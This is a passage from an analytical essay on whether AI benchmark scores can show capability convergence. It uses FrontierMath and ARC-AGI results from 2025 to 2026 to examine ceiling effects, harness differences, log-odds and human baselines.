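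Lewis finds a similar join in METR's tasks, which combine short software actions with longer projects. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, although making fewer mistakes should not make a system look weaker. Lewis explains that the two sets have different slopes, and the single curve fitted to both has a slope between them. Removing the failures on short tasks makes this curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. On his account, the time horizon and the Epoch index may both show an acceleration in 2024 because both add steeper reasoning tests at about the same point.

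The case is not conclusive. The difference in slopes may be partly a ceiling effect, as noted earlier. Lewis also grants that assuming a different curve would not change the broad picture much, since the index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. One commenter on the essay wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him. Another argued that steady progress on the Epoch index and exponential growth in time horizons express the same thing in different units. A third noted that even temperature scales involve choices of convention, and that engineers judge a measure by how well it predicts outcomes they care about.

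Epoch AI defends a more limited claim in its explanation of the index. It says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Lewis replies that calling equal gains equally "impressive" brings back the assumption in dispute.

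### The precedent in schools

Schools have faced the same problem for decades. To follow pupils from one grade to the next, test designers use vertical scaling, which links easier tests for young children to harder ones for older children, usually through questions or pupils that adjacent tests share. Lewis calls it the closest human counterpart of the Epoch index and describes it as "nightmarish". Depending on the method, children's progress may seem to speed up or level off through school, and the data offer little basis for deciding which is right.

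In a related pattern that testing specialists call "scale shrinkage", the spread of pupils' scaled scores falls from one grade to the next. Weaker pupils may be catching up, or the pattern may come from the scale. Suppose two pupils score 1 and 3 in one grade and 5 and 7 some years later, a gap of 2 both times. If every score were squared, the gap would grow from 8 to 24, and if natural logarithms were taken, it would shrink from 1.10 to 0.34. The order of the four scores is the same on all three scales.

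AI researchers have less data to work with than schools do. Lewis notes that a test of human ability may draw on hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people. The Epoch index has about 50 benchmarks, each treated as a single item, and about 200 models, most of them tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

### Claims that survive any rescaling

Even if only the order of abilities is certain, some claims about capability profiles hold on every scale that preserves that order. The table separates the case where all domains share one scale and only its intervals are uncertain from the case where each domain has its own scale and nothing connects them.

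| Claim | One scale for all domains | A separate scale for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| A new system is better than its predecessor at visual puzzles | Survives | Survives |
| A system outperforms 90% of a group of people in mathematics | Survives | Survives |
| Two tests rank systems in much the same order | Survives | Survives |
| A system is better at mathematics than at visual puzzles | Survives | Fails |
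| The gap between two domains has closed completely | Survives | Fails |
| The gap has narrowed while both domains improved | Fails | Fails |
| Progress has accelerated | Fails | Fails |

One kind of partial convergence holds on any common scale. If a system's two abilities go from 2 and 10 to 4 and 8, the new range lies inside the old one, so the gap narrows however the analyst stretches the scale. But this requires the stronger ability to decline or at least stand still, which seldom happens in AI. If the abilities instead go from 2 and 10 to 6 and 11, the gap narrows only if the rise from 10 to 11 is smaller than the rise from 2 to 6, which the order of the four values does not determine.

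Lewis allows that people can compare some intervals by judgement, without a numerical scale. Most would agree, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. If a system went from misreading most clocks to reading nearly all of them correctly, while solving only one more contest mathematics problem in a hundred, few people would doubt that the larger gain was in clock reading, its weaker domain. The invented four-domain profile from the first section is too close to judge this way.

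## Mathematics and abstract puzzles from 2025 to 2026 as a test case

Mathematics and abstract puzzles are a good test case for how much these problems matter outside invented examples, because both went through the full cycle of benchmark saturation and replacement in little more than a year. In mid-2025, leading systems made very little progress on the hardest tests in either domain. By September 2026, they were close to full marks, and harder tests had appeared.

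### Four tests in two domains

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A system can run Python code while it reasons. It then submits a short program, and a computer compares the output with the known answer, so the system doesn't have to prove its result. Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. Two were public, and scores came from the other 48. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private ones.

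*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. A system has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

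The puzzles come from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, a system is given a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each task and at least two solved it.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so a system has to explore, guess the goal and plan. The score depends on whether the system finishes and how few actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500.

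### How the scores moved

Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 form a panel that covers the whole period.

| Date | System | Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | Mathematics lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI models | 6.25% | about 3% | 3 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% | 37.6% | below −27 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 37.5% | 83.3% | −46 |
| February and May 2026 | Two different systems | 48% | 84.6% | −37 |
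| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 89.2% | −1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 95.0% | 3 |

The measured gap grows from about 3 points to about 46, then shrinks back to about 3. A constant gap in ability would produce this rise and fall as systems went from low to high scores on two tests. But it would also keep the same domain ahead throughout, whereas here the lead changes twice.

The figures vary in quality. The 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini comes from a prediction-market question, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The puzzle score beside it is for OpenAI's models of the time, and some rivals did better, so it is uncertain which of the two domains was ahead in July 2025. The 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize (2025), and both Claude models' Tier 4 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's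 toughest problems*.

For the middle of the period, Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, discussed a score of 48% on Tier 4, and IntuitionLabs reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Those scores show the best results in the field, not how one system did on both tests. GPT-5.4 Pro is better evidence because it took both. It solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and IntuitionLabs lists its ARC-AGI-2 score.

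OpenAI reported the last Tier 4 score itself. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, gives 98%, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%). OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, but this access has not obviously helped its models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have favored the problems OpenAI could see. The near-perfect score also has some support from outside OpenAI. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that FrontierMath's maintainers consider the tier saturated. ARC Prize's own table lists the 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, under an entry that pools three versions of GPT-6.

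Newer systems have hardly moved the puzzle scores. The table below selects entries from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026.

| System | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
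| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

### Distance from the floor and the ceiling

Scores near 0% or 100% limit how large the gap between two systems can be. In July 2025 the higher score was 6.25%, so the gap could not exceed 6.25 points. In September 2026 the lower score was 95.0%, so the gap could not exceed 5 points. The gap would have been small on both dates even if the systems' abilities differed greatly. A large gap was possible only between those dates, and one did appear.

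ARC-AGI-2 also meets the definition of saturation that Akhtar and colleagues proposed. The five best scores in ARC Prize's table range from 93.8% to 95.8%. With 120 tasks, this gives an index of 0.96, which they would call very high, and the scores are near the top of the scale. The practical ceiling may be lower than 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries between June and November 2026 have exactly the same score, 98.5%, which is hard to explain unless something in the remaining tasks stops every system.

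So the fall from 46 points to 3 doesn't show whether the two abilities converged. The check supports only the modest conclusion that a system scoring 95% or more on both tests has no serious weakness in either kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.5 did have such a weakness on Tier 4.

### Fixed and refreshed panels

GPT-6 Astra was run on all four tests at about the same time, so a refreshed panel can use its scores without combining results from different systems. ARC-AGI-3 appears twice because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses.

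| Mathematics test | Puzzle test | Mathematics score | Puzzle score | Mathematics lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 3 |
| Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 97.6% | 62.7% | 35 |
| Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 97.6% | 99.9% | −2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | 95.0% | −92 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 2.9% | 62.7% | −60 |
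| FrontierMath Erdős | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 2.9% | 99.9% | −97 |

Depending on the tests, the same model in the same month is either 35 points better at mathematics or 97 points worse. Chance explains little of this difference. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a set of 55 games, so the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most about 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2 conjectures out of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

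The comparison shows that a 3-point gap on the old tests doesn't mean Astra is about equally good at everything in the two domains, but it can't show which row is closest to the truth. Replacing only the mathematics test reverses the order, as in the invented example that paired a hard new mathematics test with an old puzzle test. Conjectures that specialists failed to settle for decades and puzzles that passers-by can solve are not equally difficult.

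The two ARC-AGI-3 rows use the same test and differ only in the software around the model. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them show the pattern.

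| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Adapter runs cost $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. The Standard harness seems to have largely measured how well Astra takes notes for itself.

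Earlier models show the same sensitivity. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI claimed on this basis that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had led the leaderboard with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

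Comparing scores from different harnesses creates false trends. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used two different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score still rose substantially, from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize's results table could lead readers to the same error because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming a harness.

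The Standard harness is better for ranking systems from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. For comparing one system's mathematics with its puzzle-solving, the Provider Adapter probably comes closer to the conditions of Tier 4, where a model works in one conversation of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and doesn't depend on notes to itself. Judged by the Provider Adapter scores, the refreshed puzzle test had already reached its ceiling by September. In May, scores had still been close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

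### Log-odds with error bars

Log-odds work only on tests that score each item as right or wrong. This excludes ARC-AGI-3, which gives less credit for a slow success than for a fast one. The counts below for the fixed panel follow from the published percentages.

| System | Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | Mathematics lead in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 2025 | 3 of 48 | about 4 of 120 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
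| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 100 of 120 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 107 of 120 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 114 of 120 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The ceiling did not produce the whole hump, because a ceiling effect alone would have left the log-odds lead constant, and the lead changed. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the puzzle score gained 5.0 log-odds units and the mathematics score gained 2.2. From then until September, mathematics gained 4.2 units and the puzzles gained 1.3. The measured gap opened because puzzle scores rose first and closed because mathematics scores followed.

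The turning point came between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, when the puzzles' lead over mathematics shrank by 2.0 units (standard error 0.7), too much to put down to chance. But Epoch AI changed the Tier 4 problems between those two results. A month before the update, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. If all 19 of the Tier 4 problems it later corrected or removed were private, and GPT-5.4 Pro could not have got credit for any of them, then the model solved 18 of 29 sound problems. The puzzles' lead was then 1.1 units instead of 2.1, and it shrank by only 1.0 (standard error 0.7). In that extreme case, about half of the narrowing came from the corrections, and the other half could be chance. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected set would show how much the corrections contributed.

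The September figure is almost useless for measuring a gap. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.9, which is consistent with either a lead for mathematics larger than any in the table or a clear lead for puzzles. If Astra had missed one more Tier 4 problem, the lead would have been 0.0. If four ARC-AGI-2 tasks were impossible for every system, the puzzles would lead by 0.4.

Even these error bars are too narrow, because they treat the items as a random sample and ignore differences between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, for a total of eight different problems.

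Unequal slopes could also distort the comparison. For the mathematics and puzzle gains between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 to match, Tier 4 would have to be about five times as steep as the puzzle benchmark, or three times as steep after allowing for faulty problems. The slopes of Epoch AI's newer and older benchmarks differ by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, so mathematics probably did gain more over that period, although the puzzle gain is uncertain, at 0.5 units with a standard error of 0.4.

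Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software engineering index. Epoch AI ties both indexes to its general index, but that link doesn't give them a common unit.

### Difficulty matched by human results

Log-odds show how the lead changed, but whether that change was convergence depends on which domain was more capable to begin with. The faster gains in mathematics after March 2026 evened out the profile if mathematics was the weaker domain at that point, and made it more uneven if mathematics was already the stronger one. Puzzle scores were higher, but scores also depend on the difficulty of the tests, so they don't settle which domain was ahead.

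Giving both tests to the same people could settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so. The existing human results are not comparable. At least two ordinary adults solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, and no more than ten tried it, so the average success rate was at least 20%. Tier 4 has no published human score, but its problems take specialists hours or days, so an ordinary adult would presumably solve almost none.

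If the average adult would score 50% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.1% on Tier 4, then Tier 4 is 6.9 log-odds units harder under the logistic model. Adding this difference to the log-odds lead gives the lead relative to average adults. The table compares this result with the result if the two tests are equally hard.

| System | Underlying gap if the tests are equally hard | Underlying gap if Tier 4 is 6.9 units harder |
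|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 2025 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7 | 7.7 |

Measuring difficulty against average adults reverses the trend. If the tests are equally hard, the profile became more uneven until March 2026 and then evened out. Measured against average adults, it evened out until March, as the weak domain caught up, and then became more uneven as mathematics pulled ahead again. The same reversal appears whenever Tier 4 is more than about 2 units harder than ARC-AGI-2, so it does not depend on the exact guess of 0.1%. It does depend on which people are used for comparison, because research mathematicians might find Tier 4 only a little harder than ARC-AGI-2, which would favour the first reading.

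Human scores on the ARC tests also depend on whether they describe groups or individuals. IntuitionLabs writes that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but groups of testers achieved that score together. On ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98% individually and 100% combined. The gap is larger on ARC-AGI-3, where people can complete all of the games but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Astra beat that figure on both harnesses, and in a Provider Adapter run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

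Comparison with people therefore supports convergence only up to the level of the average person. In 2025 leading systems failed puzzles that members of the public could solve, and in 2026 they overtook the average person on those puzzles and on the games that followed. The human results can't show how far the systems now exceed that level in each domain.

### Harder problems or a different ability

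The 92-point gap between ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Erdős would be evidence of a large hidden difference only if the two mathematics tests, Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős, measured the same thing. That is doubtful, because Tier 4 asks for an answer, while FrontierMath Erdős asks for a proof that a computer can check. Writing such a proof can take far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026, its written proof filled 18 pages, and the later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines prove a known theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

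Scores also depend on the budget. Astra officially settled 2 of 68 conjectures. It settled a third in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom had metered its spending at another model's lower prices, and the proof actually cost $405. Across all attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled 5. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

Some evidence points the other way, towards a single ability tested on harder items. An unsolved problem is not necessarily hard. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several open Erdős problems, although around then it solved only 15 of 48 problems on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls those Erdős problems low-hanging fruit, and one of them turned out to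 be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Open problems evidently range from easier than Tier 4 to far harder, and Bloom selected from the hard end.

Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. These results also depended heavily on the problem and little on luck, as we would expect if the problems varied widely in difficulty.

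The simple model can also account for the other systems' scores. Astra's log-odds are 3.7 on Tier 4 and −3.5 on FrontierMath Erdős, so if both tests measure one ability, the second is about 7.2 units harder. Claude Fable 5, which scored 36 of 41 on Tier 4, should then settle 0.4 conjectures on average and none about 69% of the time. GPT-5.5, which scored about 75% on Tier 4, should do worse still. Both settled none. These zeros are consistent with harder items in the same domain, but equally consistent with a separate skill at formal proof that only Astra had begun to acquire. Because only one of the five systems scored above zero, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

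Progress since the launch slightly favours a shared ladder of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, by anyone and by any method, and credits many of them to a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty, yet a quarter of them were solved in about two months. But this count is not comparable with the 2.9%, because the solutions did not have to follow the benchmark's protocol or its limits of $300 and 72 hours.

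A cleaner test would ask for research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The First Proof project, described by Adamczewski and Bloom, did this with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. On seven of them, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems. Such problems may fill part of the gap in difficulty between Tier 4 and the conjectures, though ten are too few to place them on a scale.

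Solved conjectures also become less useful for testing later models, because their proofs can enter those models' training data. Future comparisons may have to leave out the 17 solved conjectures and use the remaining 51. Manrique and colleagues propose a benchmark that stays usable as results improve. It records the best proven upper and lower bounds on ten unsolved quantities in combinatorics, and each better bound becomes the one to beat. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 bounds. Agents built on two newer models then started from those results and improved 19 of them again. Most of the improvements only caught up with bounds that mathematicians had already published, but the benchmark could still measure them. Its designers chose not to combine the 20 records into one score, so the method can show that mathematics is still advancing but doesn't give analysts a number to compare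 with a puzzle score.

### The argument that the narrowing is illusory, premise by premise

The argument against convergence in these two domains has five premises. If all of them were true, the narrowing from 46 points to 3 would be an illusion.

| Premise | Do the data support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On one pair of tests, the measured gap between mathematics and puzzles shrank | Mostly | It fell from 46 points to 3, but Epoch AI corrected the mathematics test in between |
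| By September 2026 both tests were too close to their ceilings to show a large gap | Yes | The gap could not exceed 5 points |
| Harder tests in the same domains bring a large gap back | Partly | Some pairs give gaps of 35 to 97 points and one gives 2, and the Erdős conjectures may demand a different skill |
| That gap reflects the systems' abilities, not the difficulty of the tests or the harness | No | Nobody has matched the tests for difficulty, and the harness alone can move a score by 36 points or more |
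| The underlying gap did not shrink | Unknown | It shrank after March 2026 if the tests are equally hard, and grew if Tier 4 is much harder |

The argument depends on the claim that the underlying gap did not shrink, which has no firm support but isn't clearly false. Measured against the average adult, the most natural human yardstick, mathematics seems to have pulled further ahead between March and September 2026, but this relies on a guess about how average adults would do on Tier 4. The premises that hold justify a weaker conclusion, that the narrowing in the scores is not evidence of convergence.

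The evidence does not establish that the abilities converged, either. Puzzles led by 2.1 units of log-odds in March, and that lead had vanished by June. This shows convergence only if puzzles were really the stronger domain in March, and checking that again requires people to take both tests. Establishing convergence would also require GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the corrected problems, because the faulty ones may account for half of the change.
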